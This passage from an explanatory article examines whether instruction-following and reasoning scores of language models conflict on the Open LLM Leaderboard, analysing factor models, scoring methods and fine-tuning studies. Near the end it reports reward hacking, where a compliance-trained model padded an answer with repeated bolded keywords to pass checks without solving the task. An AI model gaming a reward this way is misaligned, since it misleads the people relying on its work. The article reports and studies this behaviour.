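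Federiakin did the analysis twice, once with the raw scores and once with scores the leaderboard had corrected for guessing. The first, second and fourth rows below are Federiakin's estimates, and the other two are calculated from them as in the two-item example.

| | Corrected for guessing | Raw |
|---|---|---|
| Loading of IFEval | 0.595 | 0.593 |
| Loading of MuSR | 0.521 | 0.599 |
| Correlation implied by the general factor | 0.31 | 0.36 |
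| Residual correlation | −0.107 | −0.162 |
| Overall correlation | 0.24 | 0.25 |

With the corrected scores, for instance, the loadings imply a correlation of 0.595 × 0.521 = 0.31 between IFEval and MuSR. The general factor leaves 64.6% of the variance unexplained for IFEval and 72.9% for MuSR, so the negative residual correlation lowers this by 0.107 × √(0.646 × 0.729), or about 0.07, to 0.24. Better instruction followers on the leaderboard therefore still tended to score higher on MuSR. The tendency was weak, but it would have been only somewhat stronger without the negative residual correlation.

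The negative residual correlation between IFEval and MuSR appears in both the raw and the corrected scores, which makes it more credible. Other residuals were less stable. In the raw scores, IFEval also had a negative residual correlation with GPQA, the graduate-level science test, and at −0.207 it was stronger than the one with MuSR. The search on the corrected scores did not select this pair, so correcting for guessing can change which benchmarks seem to conflict.

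The two studies agree despite using different methods, but both use data from the same leaderboard, with the tests run the same way, so their agreement is not a replication on new data. Federiakin also found the pair by searching for the best improvement in fit, rather than predicting it.

### Which characteristics push the two factors apart?

A negative residual doesn't reveal what kinds of language model do well on one benchmark and badly on the other. Hardy and colleagues therefore added a regression to the bifactor model. It estimates each ability from the information that the leaderboard records about a language model:

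ability = constant + β × log₁₀(number of parameters) + effects of type, chat template and architecture + contributor effect + remainder

The type is a label such as "chat model" or "pretrained". The chat-template flag records whether the leaderboard wrapped the prompts in conversation markers. The architecture term marks mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. The regression includes a contributor effect because the same person or company often submits many similar models. Hardy and colleagues repeated the regression on 500 random sets of items.

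The table gives their estimates for general ability and for the two specific factors. The number in brackets is each estimate's reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Characteristic | General ability | IFEval factor | MuSR factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many parameters | +1.05 (0.97) | −0.08 (0.39) | +0.04 (0.07) |
| Chat template on | −0.22 (0.86) | +1.82 (0.99) | −1.03 (0.47) |
| Type: chat model | −1.05 (0.64) | −0.84 (0.72) | +0.52 (0.36) |
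| Type: fine-tuned for a domain | −1.16 (0.98) | −0.80 (0.95) | +0.39 (0.45) |
| Type: merge | −0.65 (0.89) | −0.79 (0.95) | +0.41 (0.31) |
| Type: pretrained only | −1.19 (0.76) | −0.86 (0.91) | +0.70 (0.80) |
| Type: continued pretraining | −1.51 (0.99) | −1.05 (0.86) | +0.72 (0.77) |
| Mixture of experts | −0.84 (0.97) | +0.01 (0.00) | −0.08 (0.27) |

These coefficients are in units of ability, not percentage points. In this kind of regression, one unit is conventionally the standard deviation of the ability among language models with the same recorded characteristics. How much a change in ability affects the pass rate depends on how strongly the item reflects that ability. For example, if a language model has a 50% chance of passing an item that reflects the MuSR factor with a strength of 1, a drop of 1.03 in that factor lowers the chance to 26%. If the strength is 0.3, the same drop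 lowers it only to 42%.

The coefficients for IFEval and MuSR have opposite signs in every row, but most of the rows add little evidence of a trade-off.

The chat-template flag has by far the largest coefficients, +1.82 for IFEval and −1.03 for MuSR, and they differ a lot in reliability. Hardy and colleagues define reliability as follows, where the variance is that of the coefficient across the random sets of items:

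reliability = coefficient² / (coefficient² + variance)

The IFEval coefficient's reliability of 0.99 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.2, so the flag went with much better IFEval results whichever items were drawn. For MuSR, a reliability of 0.47 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.1, slightly more than the size of the coefficient itself. The estimate of −1.03 is thus an average over sets of items that gave very different coefficients, some of them probably positive. The coefficients may vary this much partly because the MuSR factor is hard to measure.

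The "chat model" label has the opposite signs, −0.84 for IFEval and +0.52 for MuSR. These coefficients are relative to a comparison group, so they don't show that turning a language model into a chat model makes it worse at following instructions and better at soft reasoning. Hardy and colleagues' code enters the type as one variable with several categories, and the software leaves out one category and measures the others against it. All five types in the table have coefficients, even "pretrained only", so the comparison group must be another type, which the paper doesn't name. It may be multimodal models (those that also handle images, for example), which Federiakin mentions as a type on the same leaderboard but which are missing from Hardy and colleagues' table.

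Whatever the comparison group is, it affects all five types equally. If it did well on IFEval and badly on MuSR relative to its general ability, all five types would have a negative coefficient for IFEval and a positive one for MuSR, as they do. The five rows are therefore not five separate signs of a trade-off.

Subtracting one type's coefficient from another's removes the comparison group. These are the differences from language models that developers only pretrained:

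| Type | IFEval factor | MuSR factor |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model | +0.02 | −0.18 |
| Fine-tuned for a domain | +0.06 | −0.31 |
| Merge | +0.07 | −0.29 |
| Continued pretraining | −0.19 | +0.02 |

Chat models, domain-specific models and merges now score slightly higher than purely pretrained models on the IFEval factor and lower on the MuSR factor, which fits a trade-off. But the IFEval gains are close to zero, and the MuSR coefficients are mostly unreliable. With the chat-template flag held constant, labelling a model as a chat model hardly affects its predicted IFEval factor score. This is odd if the labels record training accurately, because instruction tuning normally raises IFEval scores a great deal. A likely reason is that most chat models ran with the template on, so the flag absorbs the effect of their training. Hardy and colleagues also label the flag as standing for instruction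 tuning.

The flag also isn't associated with worse reasoning in general. Its coefficient is −0.66 for the GPQA factor (reliability 0.44), but +0.29 for the MATH factor (reliability 0.86) and close to zero for BBH. If tuning for compliance damaged multi-step reasoning itself, the damage would probably show up in competition mathematics.

Hardy and colleagues report inconsistent results on model size. Their text describes a small but significant negative relationship between size and the MuSR factor, but their table of coefficients lists +0.04, with a reliability of 0.07. The text may refer to trend lines fitted separately to the estimated abilities. Either way, the effect is tiny compared with the 1.05 that ten times as many parameters add to general ability, and it doesn't support the idea that larger models lose soft reasoning.

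Another weakness is that the regression, according to the published code, adjusts for who submitted a language model and how large it is, but not for its base model, such as Llama or Qwen. If the descendants of one base model ran with a chat template more often and were also weak on MuSR, the chat-template flag would get a negative coefficient even if the template itself had no effect.

### The fine-tuning explanation in four premises

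Hardy and colleagues suggest that the techniques that make language models better at following instructions may slightly impair the flexible reasoning that MuSR requires. This would be an "alignment tax", a loss of capability that comes from training a model to behave as its developers want. They base this on "several covariates" associated with better instruction following and worse results on the MuSR factor. In their table, however, only the chat-template flag has a clearly positive coefficient for IFEval. The only other positive coefficient, +0.01 for mixture-of-experts models, has a reliability of zero.

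They also warn that their estimates "should not be interpreted causally". The data are observational, the leaderboard's labels are of unknown quality, and the submitted models don't represent language models in general. The alignment tax is therefore a hypothesis that their results suggest but that they didn't test.

Hardy and colleagues don't explain how such an impairment would arise. The idea that concise answers are to blame comes from Federiakin, who offers two possible reasons for the negative residual. Developers may optimise some models heavily for strict compliance and short, direct answers, and others for open-ended reasoning. IFEval may also reward concise compliance, while MuSR may require a more exploratory chain of thought. Federiakin presents both reasons as hypotheses and doesn't test them.

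For fine-tuning to explain the negative covariance in this way, four things have to be true:

1. Some kinds of tuning make language models comply better with explicit demands.
2. The same tuning makes their reasoning shorter or narrower.
3. Shorter or narrower reasoning lowers their scores on MuSR.
4. The language models on the leaderboard differ enough in this kind of tuning to affect the covariance.

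The opposite argument is that training for long reasoning raises MuSR scores and weakens compliance. It needs its own evidence, because a developer could damage either reasoning or compliance without damaging the other.

Jin and colleagues' comparison leaves little doubt that tuning can improve compliance, since instruction-tuned models scored much higher on IFEval than their base models.

The leaderboard analyses can't show whether this tuning also shortens reasoning, because they use only passes, fails and scores, which don't measure how long or varied a language model's reasoning was. Complying with instructions can sometimes make answers longer, since some IFEval prompts set a minimum length. If tuning does shorten answers, it might be because the example answers happen to be short, and a developer could use longer ones without giving up compliance.

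Short reasoning could plausibly lower MuSR scores, since the stories require many steps of inference, but simply asking GPT-4 to think step by step barely helped it with the murder mysteries. This effect would also matter for this data set only if the models on the leaderboard wrote out any reasoning before answering MuSR questions.

The last premise concerns the whole population of language models, because even a severe trade-off would not affect the covariance if all developers tuned their models in the same way. In a separate analysis, Hardy and colleagues divided the variation in benchmark scores among its sources. Choices about tuning and deployment (type, chat template, architecture, merging and numerical precision) accounted for 1.9% of the variation by raising or lowering scores on all six benchmarks together. The same choices accounted for another 4.9% by raising scores on some benchmarks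 relative to others, which is the kind of variation that a trade-off would produce. Differences in difficulty between the benchmarks accounted for 43%.

The chat-template flag alone could have a noticeable effect. By the rule for an omitted characteristic, it adds the product of its two coefficients times its own variance to the covariance between the IFEval and MuSR factors. For a characteristic that a share p of the language models have, the variance is p × (1 − p). If the template was on for half of them, the contribution would be:

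1.82 × (−1.03) × 0.25 = −0.47

If the flag was on for only a tenth of the models, the contribution would be −0.17. Both shares are invented, and the MuSR coefficient is so unstable that the true figure could be much closer to zero. But −0.47 would be substantial, since each factor has a remaining variance of about 1. The flag would make this contribution whether it reflects how developers trained the language models or only how the leaderboard presented the questions to them.

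## Could the statistics or the scoring produce the negative covariance?

The scoring could produce at least part of the negative covariance. The leaderboard had models write answers for IFEval, which tests instruction following, but not for MuSR, which tests soft reasoning. The statistical explanations are weaker because most of them would affect every pair of tests, not just these two.

### How the leaderboard ran the tests

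Hugging Face, the company behind the leaderboard, ran the tests with software from the research group EleutherAI. EleutherAI's *Leaderboard evaluations* classifies two of the six tests as generative, meaning the model writes an answer, and the other four as multiple choice. Hugging Face's documentation lists matching settings, including the number of worked examples in each prompt.

| Test | What the software scored | Worked examples |
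|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Written answer | 0 |
| MATH | Written answer | 4 |
| BBH | Probabilities of the options | 3 |
| MMLU-Pro | Probabilities of the options | 5 |
| GPQA | Probabilities of the options | 0 |
| MuSR | Probabilities of the options | 0 |

On the multiple-choice tests, the software uses the model to calculate how probable each option is as a continuation of the question, and counts the most probable option as the model's answer. For MuSR, the software also adjusts for the length of the options, since longer text tends to be less probable.

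Suppose that after the mystery about Mack's murder, a model assigns a 2% probability to the continuation "Mackenzie" and 1% to "Ana". Mackenzie is the murderer, so the model passes. The software ignores the remaining 97%, which belongs to other continuations such as "The" or "Based on".

No model on the leaderboard therefore wrote a chain of thought before answering a MuSR question, even if its developer had trained it to reason at length. By contrast, when Sprague and colleagues introduced the test, they had models write their answers. Tuning for short answers can't have lowered the leaderboard's MuSR scores by shortening the written reasoning, because the models wrote none. This rules out the simplest form of the fine-tuning explanation, at least for these data. For the same reason, training for long reasoning can't have raised the scores by giving a model more room to work through a story.

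The scoring also affects what the MuSR scores mean, because the models had to complete every step of inference without writing it out. Few models did better than random guessing on MuSR, according to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, which announced the leaderboard's new set of tests.

Tuning could still have lowered the scores indirectly, in at least two ways. It might make a model forget some of what it has learned, so that it understands the story less well. Federiakin suspects such forgetting, because chat models and models tuned for a particular domain more often had unusually low estimates of general ability. Tuning might also change how a model begins its answers. A chat model usually starts with a sentence, so a bare name right after the question may be very improbable, whichever suspect it names. Comparing the probabilities of two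 such names may then be a poor guide to which suspect the model would accuse if it wrote an answer.

The first effect would be a real loss of ability, while the second would be a measurement problem that would disappear as soon as the model could write. We can't distinguish between them using the leaderboard's scores.

The same ambiguity affects a comparison in the leaderboard's announcement. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 4.92 on GPQA and the pretrained version scored 19.67, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100. The tuned model therefore answered about 29% of the questions correctly, and the pretrained version about 40%. Hugging Face wondered whether Meta's extensive instruction tuning had harmed the model's expert knowledge. It may have, but GPQA, like MuSR, is scored from the model's probabilities with no worked examples, so the score may also understate the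 tuned model's knowledge.

Scoring errors had already made some models look falsely weak on the leaderboard's first version. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the software treated a colon as the end of an answer, which penalised wordy models. Some models that scored zero for this reason later did well on the much harder MATH problems.

### The chat template as an evaluation setting

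Developers usually tune chat models with the conversation markers of a chat template, but an evaluator can leave them out. The chat-template flag in Hardy and colleagues' regression may therefore reflect either how developers trained a model or how the leaderboard presented the questions. This flag had the regression's largest coefficients for IFEval and MuSR.

Researchers can separate the two by running the same model with and without the template. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) describes this comparison for six models, each given 200 mathematics questions with the same content in both prompts. The template lowered accuracy for all six, usually substantially. Each model's parameters were the same in both conditions, so training can't explain the difference.

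The result shows that the setting can matter a great deal, but it doesn't carry over directly to MuSR because the questions were mathematical and the test doesn't appear to have used option probabilities. On the leaderboard, the template was associated with slightly better results on the MATH factor. This doesn't contradict the result, because the leaderboard's flag compares different models, and those run with the template may have been better trained for mathematics.

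*LLM DNA* (2025) compared the two settings for a different purpose, detecting from models' responses whether one model descends from another. Detection was one to three percentage points more accurate without the template. The paper suggests that omitting it also makes comparisons between chat and base models fairer, because both then receive the prompt as plain text to continue.

Other researchers adapt the prompt to each kind of model. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) gave instruction-tuned models a direct question, in the chat template if there was one, and base models a statement to complete. It also found that ranking options by probability doesn't scale in the same way as asking a model for its answer. A model's position may therefore differ between a test scored by option probabilities and the same test with written answers.

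The most useful experiment would be to run the same models on MuSR with and without the template, scoring each run by option probabilities and again by written answers. Nobody appears to have published this comparison. Hugging Face now lists the leaderboard among its archived projects, so new submissions won't provide the missing results.

In the regression, the template's coefficients are positive for IFEval and MATH, the two tests with written answers. The other four tests use option probabilities. Their coefficients are close to zero for BBH and MMLU-Pro, which include worked examples, and negative for GPQA and MuSR, which don't. One possible reason is that a model addressed as a chat partner tends to reply with a sentence unless examples show that the reply should be a bare option. However, the coefficients for GPQA and MuSR varied a lot between sets of items, and with only six tests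 the pattern could be a coincidence.

### How a hidden trait could link the tests

Hardy and colleagues mention characteristics that a statistical model could leave out, including "format adherence" (an AI model's tendency to produce answers in a particular form) and a bias towards certain answer options that some AI models share.

Suppose that models differ in how strongly they favour full, conversational answers, and that this trait has a variance of 1. Suppose also that it affects IFEval items with a strength of +0.4, because IFEval asks for complete responses, and both MuSR and GPQA items with a strength of −0.3, because their scoring depends on bare options. By the rule for an omitted characteristic, the trait then adds these amounts to the covariances:

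- IFEval and MuSR: 0.4 × (−0.3) = −0.12
- GPQA and MuSR: (−0.3) × (−0.3) = +0.09

Reasoning ability doesn't affect either figure. If such a trait affects the scores, residual correlations should be positive between tests with the same kind of scoring and negative between tests with different kinds. Federiakin's analyses allow a rough check. The table lists every residual correlation that his two searches added to the single-factor model, with a dash where a search didn't add the pair.

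| Pair | Scoring | Raw scores | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MuSR | Same | +0.219 | +0.097 |
| BBH and MuSR | Same | – | +0.225 |
| GPQA and MMLU-Pro | Same | – | +0.181 |
| IFEval and MATH | Same | +0.123 | – |
| IFEval and GPQA | Different | −0.207 | – |
| IFEval and MuSR | Different | −0.162 | −0.107 |
| MATH and MMLU-Pro | Different | +0.209 | – |

Six of the seven pairs have the expected sign. The exception is MATH and MMLU-Pro, which makes sense because MMLU-Pro includes mathematics and science questions.

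The benchmarks' content could also explain the other pairs. Federiakin suggests that BBH and MuSR require multi-step reasoning, GPQA and MMLU-Pro depend on retrieving knowledge, and IFEval and MATH require models to handle technical notation. He found the positive link between GPQA and MuSR in the raw scores puzzling, since GPQA tests expert knowledge and MuSR tests reasoning over a long story. Shared scoring would make that link less puzzling.

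The table doesn't prove that scoring causes the negative residual, because there are only seven pairs from six tests and the two searches used the same models. But it makes a broad conflict between compliance and reasoning less likely. Such a conflict should make the residual between IFEval and MATH negative, but it is positive in the raw scores.

### Does removing general ability create a conflict?

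Statistical adjustment alone can create negative correlations. If six test scores are uncorrelated and vary equally across models, subtracting each model's average from its scores makes them negatively correlated. The adjusted scores must add up to zero for each model, so a model that is above its average on one test must be below it on at least one other.

The size of the effect follows from this. Let v be the variance of each adjusted score and c the covariance between any two of them. The variance of their sum consists of six variances and 30 covariances (each of the 15 pairs counts twice). Since the sum is always zero, so is its variance:

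6v + 30c = 0

This gives c = −v / 5, or a correlation of −0.20. Comparing each model's scores with its own average will therefore show a trade-off even if the abilities are unrelated.

The bifactor model doesn't define general ability as an AI model's average score, so what remains of the benchmark scores after accounting for general ability doesn't have to add up to zero. If the bifactor model's assumptions hold, an IFEval item and a MuSR item should have no remaining association, and the figure of −0.20 doesn't apply.

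A weaker version of the problem can still occur when the assumptions fail. Suppose that two tests share something besides general ability, such as their scoring. The statistical model may attribute some of this overlap to general ability, making both tests' loadings too high. If so, it will overestimate their correlations with the remaining tests, leaving negative residuals. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that bifactor models are known to exaggerate the general factor in data on people, and that nobody has studied whether they do so for language models.

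Federiakin's single-factor estimates suggest that inflated loadings explain little of the gap between the implied and overall correlations of IFEval and MuSR. In the scores corrected for guessing, IFEval and MuSR had initial loadings of 0.591 and 0.547, which imply a correlation of 0.32, while the overall correlation was about 0.24. When he added the four residual correlations, MuSR's loading fell to 0.521 and the implied correlation fell to 0.31. This removed only about 0.01 of the original gap of nearly 0.09. In the raw scores, the implied correlation barely changed.

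Two further findings give reason to doubt that the adjustment alone produced the result. First, a general factor that was too strong should overestimate the associations between many pairs of benchmarks, but Hardy and colleagues' structures mostly underestimated them. Second, the chat template was associated with slightly lower general ability in their regression. If its negative coefficient for MuSR merely offset an exaggerated gain in general ability, its coefficient for general ability should be positive.

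### Selection of models

The leaderboard contains only models that someone chose to submit. This selection can also create a negative correlation, because a model that is weak in one respect may have to be strong in another to be worth submitting.

Take two independent abilities that follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, and keep only the models whose combined ability is above average. As in the earlier example, write the abilities as a + t and a − t, where a is half their sum and t is half their difference. At first, a and t each have a variance of 0.5, so the correlation between the abilities is zero. Keeping only models with a positive a reduces its variance to about 0.18 and leaves the variance of t unchanged. The correlation becomes:

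(0.18 − 0.5) / (0.18 + 0.5) ≈ −0.47

Among the models that remain, the two abilities appear to conflict, although selection hasn't changed any model.

The leaderboard ranks models by their average on six tests, which weakens the effect of selection. If six abilities are independent and only models with an above-average total remain, the correlation between any two abilities is about −0.12, because a model can make up for one weak ability with any of the other five. Selection on the average would also affect every pair of tests in much the same way, so it doesn't explain why IFEval and MuSR stand out.

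In practice, the selection was also much looser than this. Hugging Face let users vote on which models to test first and highlighted models it considered important, but the leaderboard contains many weak ones. The average pass rate on its MATH items was 12.4%.

Developers' choices about which models to submit could make instruction following and reasoning appear to conflict. This would happen if they tended to submit models that were excellent at either ability and kept back those that were mediocre at both. Testing this would require scores for the models they never submitted.

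### Unreliable factors and related models

Hardy and colleagues estimate the reliability of the MuSR factor in the bifactor model at 0.29, compared with 0.68 for the IFEval factor. This means that only about 29% of the variation in models' estimated scores on the MuSR factor reflects real differences, and the rest is noise. (The figure comes from small sets of items, so scores based on all of MuSR would be more reliable.)

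Noise of this kind doesn't normally create a negative correlation. If the errors in two measurements are independent, they pull the correlation towards zero:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(0.68 × 0.29) ≈ 0.44 × true correlation

A true correlation of −0.5 between the two factors would therefore appear as about −0.22. Low reliability makes precise estimates less trustworthy and makes it less certain what the MuSR factor represents, but it could hide a real trade-off as easily as exaggerate one.

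However, errors in estimated factor scores aren't always independent. A model that does well on IFEval by luck may receive too high an estimate of general ability. Its MuSR results are then lower than expected for that ability, which lowers its estimate on the MuSR factor. Subtracting an average has a similar effect. These linked errors matter most in analyses that first estimate each model's scores and then compare them.

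The close relationships between models are a more serious problem. Hugging Face says some submissions went through more than 20 rounds of tuning or merging. Standard calculations that treat related models as independent make the results look more precise than they are.

For example, Federiakin's estimate of the residual covariance between IFEval and MuSR, using the corrected scores, is −0.068, with a standard error of 0.014. The estimate is nearly five standard errors below zero, which would normally leave little doubt that the covariance is negative. But if the 1,543 models in his data carried only as much information as about 154 unrelated models, the standard error would rise by a factor of √10, to about 0.044, and the estimate would be only 1.5 standard errors below zero. The actual loss of information is unknown, so this calculation doesn't show that the result is due to chance.

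Related models can also determine whether the covariance is positive or negative. If one popular base model happened to score high on IFEval and low on MuSR for its general ability, hundreds of its descendants would repeat the pattern. The negative covariance would then reflect one developer's pretraining rather than a conflict that arises in fine-tuning. Hardy and colleagues' regression doesn't adjust for the base model, so a better test would be to repeat the analysis separately for each base model's descendants.

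### A stronger negative residual on the older leaderboard

Federiakin also found a negative residual correlation in the leaderboard's first version, which had six different tests and 3,792 models. Once he accounted for a general factor, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA had a residual correlation of −0.564, several times stronger than the one between IFEval and MuSR. HellaSwag is the test of sensible continuations that Cai and colleagues used, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids popular misconceptions.

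The figure makes the conflict look larger than it is. The general factor explains about 87% of the variance in HellaSwag scores, so the strong residual correlation applies only to the remaining 13% or so. The loadings imply a correlation of 0.61 between the two tests, and the residual lowers it by about 0.15, to 0.46. For IFEval and MuSR, the reduction is about 0.07 in the corrected scores and 0.10 in the raw ones. The older pair's conflict is therefore about twice as large on this measure, rather than five times as large.

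Federiakin suggests that common sense may conflict with factual accuracy, because a misconception can seem like the most sensible continuation. Tuning could also contribute if it teaches models to reject misconceptions and makes them slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Contaminated tuning data may explain part of the pattern too. According to Hugging Face, some developers had included TruthfulQA questions in their tuning data, which raised their models' scores without necessarily making them more truthful. This affects only one of the tests, so it wouldn't produce a negative residual by itself, but it would if the same tuning also lowered HellaSwag scores.

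The statistical model was also unstable. When Federiakin added one more residual correlation, the model produced a negative variance, which is impossible, so he reported the model without that correlation. Neither HellaSwag nor TruthfulQA tests strict compliance or reasoning over long stories, so a negative residual between two benchmarks does not specifically indicate a conflict between those two abilities.

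### How much variation could tuning explain?

Hardy and colleagues divide the variation in benchmark scores by source, which puts a rough limit on the effect. The relevant share is the 4.9% that comes from tuning and deployment choices raising scores on some benchmarks relative to others. That share falls only slightly, to 4.6%, when they account for model size, and a second estimation method gives a plausible range of about 2% to 7%.

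The 4.9% is a variance of 17.2 on the leaderboard's 0 to 100 scale, or a standard deviation of about four points. A typical combination of choices therefore moves a model's score on one benchmark by about four points relative to its other scores.

The negative residual is also small, however. Almost half of the total variation comes from some benchmarks being harder than others, which doesn't affect correlations between benchmarks. Excluding that variation raises the share from 4.9% to about 9%. If IFEval and MuSR both had this average share, and all of it were a perfect trade-off between them, their correlation would fall by about 0.09. This is close to the reductions of 0.07 and 0.10 in Federiakin's data, although the two analyses use different samples and scales.

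Tuning and deployment choices could therefore account for the whole negative residual, but only in the extreme case where they lower the score on one test by as much as they raise it on the other. The limit isn't strict, because these choices may affect IFEval more than the average benchmark. The leaderboard also doesn't record each developer's training details. Some of the differences in training appear in the separate 3.7% of the variation that comes from some contributors' models doing relatively better on particular benchmarks.

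The 4.9% includes the effect of evaluation settings, such as the chat template, as well as training, so some of it would remain even if fine-tuning had no effect on reasoning.

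## Does tuning for compliance and short answers weaken reasoning?

When developers train a model for compliance alone, its answers generally get worse, but in most experiments its accuracy on reasoning tests hardly changes. In the two main exceptions, one model lost accuracy in mathematics after learning compliance by copying a stronger model's answers, and two models that had only been pretrained began to skip the working in mathematics problems. These experiments test each model before and after training, so unlike a leaderboard, they can show what the training did.

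### The alignment tax

The term "alignment tax" became widely known after OpenAI tuned GPT-3 with human feedback to produce InstructGPT. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues reported that people preferred InstructGPT's answers, but the tuning had lowered scores on several standard tests. These included DROP, a reading test whose questions often require counting or arithmetic, and HellaSwag, the test of sensible continuations. The researchers greatly reduced these losses by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the tuning.

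That tax came from training on human preferences, which is quite different from rewarding an exact word count. Developers now also tune the same model for several skills, including reasoning and compliance. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes this kind of tuning for a family of open models that the Allen Institute for AI built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Pyatkin and colleagues, who created IFBench, later took the preference-tuned Tülu 3 model with eight billion parameters and trained it for compliance alone. They report these scores, in percent:

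| Training stage | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 | 76.2 | 65.9 | 69.7 |
| Then preference tuning | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 | 68.7 | 68.7 |
| Then reinforcement learning on mathematics and compliance | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 87.6 | 68.2 | 69.0 |
| Or reinforcement learning on compliance alone | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 | 66.4 | 68.9 |

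The last two rows are alternatives that both start from the preference-tuned model. AlpacaEval 2 measures general answer quality. A language model compares each answer with one from a reference model, and the score is the share of comparisons the tested model wins, adjusted for answer length. MMLU tests academic knowledge.

Preference tuning raised IFEval and GSM8K scores by about eight points each and lowered BBH by one. The combined reinforcement learning used roughly 30,000 prompts, half testing compliance and half posing mathematics problems. It improved both skills and barely changed scores on BBH or on DROP, where InstructGPT had lost ground. The model with 70 billion parameters gained less than a point on IFEval, MATH and BBH. One round of training can therefore improve both compliance and mathematics, but these results don't isolate the effect of compliance training, because the mathematics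 problems may have offset any damage.

Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 models offer another comparison, since they start from the same pretrained models as Tülu 3. (The BBH scores in *Tulu 3* are about three points lower than those in the table above, so the test setups probably differed.)

| Model | IFEval (%) | BBH (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, 8 billion | 80.6 | 62.8 | 42.5 |
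| Tülu 3, 8 billion | 82.4 | 66.0 | 43.7 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, 70 billion | 88.0 | 73.8 | 56.4 |
| Tülu 3, 70 billion | 83.2 | 82.0 | 63.0 |

The smaller Tülu 3 model does better than Meta's version on every test in the table. The larger one follows instructions less well than Meta's but reasons better. The two developers tuned the same base model on different data at every stage, so Meta may have had better compliance data and worse reasoning data. The results therefore don't show that improving one skill harmed the other.

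### Compliance data in a broad mix

A cleaner test is to remove part of the training data and train again. The Tülu 3 researchers did this for instruction tuning, leaving out synthetic data they had created for mathematics, coding and precise instruction following.

| Test | With the data (%) | Without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 72.8 | 53.6 |
| BBH | 67.9 | 68.3 |
| DROP | 61.3 | 62.2 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 76.8 |
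| MATH | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 13.5 |

Including the data raised the IFEval score by 19 points, and no reasoning score fell by as much as one point. The mathematics scores are hard to interpret because the data included mathematics problems. The data didn't target BBH or DROP, so those scores are more informative. They fell by 0.4 and 0.9 points, which could be due to chance.

Pushing compliance further seemed to make the models slightly worse at other tasks. In preference tuning, the combination of data sets with the best IFEval score had a slightly lower average across all tests, so the researchers chose a compromise for the final model. Some reinforcement learning runs reached 84.8% on IFEval, above the final model's 82.4%, but *Tulu 3* reports that models from such runs tended to do worse on other measures. It doesn't specify whether those measures were reasoning tests.

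### Rewarding compliance alone

Pyatkin and colleagues' compliance training included no mathematics that could have offset harm to reasoning. Instruction-following scores rose by 11 points on IFEval and 19 on IFBench, while reasoning scores rose by 0.2 points on BBH and fell by 1.1 on GSM8K. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so chance alone moves a score by about one point, and the drop may not reflect weaker reasoning.

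The model's MMLU score fell by 2.3 points, which is harder to attribute to chance because the test has more than 14,000 questions. The largest loss was on AlpacaEval 2, where its win rate fell from 33.5% to 21.3%. Compliance training therefore harmed the general quality of this model's answers much more than its multi-step reasoning.

However, the test setup may hide some damage. *Tulu 3* tests models on GSM8K with eight step-by-step worked examples in the prompt, and on BBH with three. Pyatkin and colleagues report an identical GSM8K score for the starting model, so they probably used the same setup. These examples show a model how to lay out its reasoning, so a model that would no longer do this without them could still score well.

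Pyatkin and colleagues also list a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion parameters that scored 87.8% on IFEval after compliance training but only 15.3% on GSM8K and 26.0% on BBH. The training started from a base model that had received no other tuning, and the table doesn't give that model's earlier scores, so we can't compare its reasoning before and after. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the low results to the lack of other tuning.

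### Why answers get worse

An example from Pyatkin and colleagues shows how a model can pass the checks with a useless answer. The prompt is a question about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. It also requires at least 972 words, at least six highlighted sections, the keywords "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder", and five uses of "interview". The trained model repeated those five words in bold, over and over. It had learned to exploit the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

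The model may still have been able to solve the problem, since the reward didn't depend on getting the price right. When Pyatkin and colleagues added reward for answers that a separate preference model rated highly and subtracted some for low-rated ones, the AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6%. The gains in compliance shrank, with IFEval at 86.1% and IFBench at 30%.

The loss of quality extends beyond one model. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) applied compliance-only training to Tülu 3 (8 billion parameters) and two Qwen3 models (1.7 and 4 billion), training each Qwen3 model both with and without a written chain of thought. On average across these five settings, IFBench scores rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, but a language model's rating of how well each answer dealt with the underlying request fell from 4.5 to 3.0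 on a scale from 1 to 10.

Ratings fell even where training brought no gain in compliance. Where a model had already passed the check before training, the rating fell by 1.3 points. Where it had failed before training and passed afterwards, the rating fell by about two points, though some decline is understandable in these cases because a difficult demand can force an awkward answer.

Yoon and colleagues found the same pattern in OLMo 3, a family of publicly released models. They compared three pairs of models from before and after reinforcement learning, and in every pair the later version followed instructions better but gave worse answers. OLMo 3's developers also included other tasks in the reinforcement learning, so the compliance reward may not be the only cause.

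An earlier paper, *Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024), found signs of this split without any compliance reward. Diddee and Ippolito tuned LLaMA-7B, an early open model, on different selections from four collections of example answers. Some selections were random, while others favoured long answers or answers a model had rated highly. Across the tuned models, IFEval accuracy and AlpacaEval win rate were only weakly correlated with 1,000 training examples, and the correlation was close to negative with 10,000, the largest selection size.

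Diddee and Ippolito show this in plots and don't give a correlation coefficient. They also used only 300 AlpacaEval prompts, and noisy win rates would weaken any real correlation. Still, if one general skill of "following instructions" determined both scores, the correlation should have been clearly positive. But AlpacaEval isn't a reasoning test, so a model can lose on it by being curt, dull or unhelpful while reasoning as well as before.

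### Compliance training and mathematics

Two experiments from 2026 looked at what compliance-only training does to mathematics, and they came to different conclusions.

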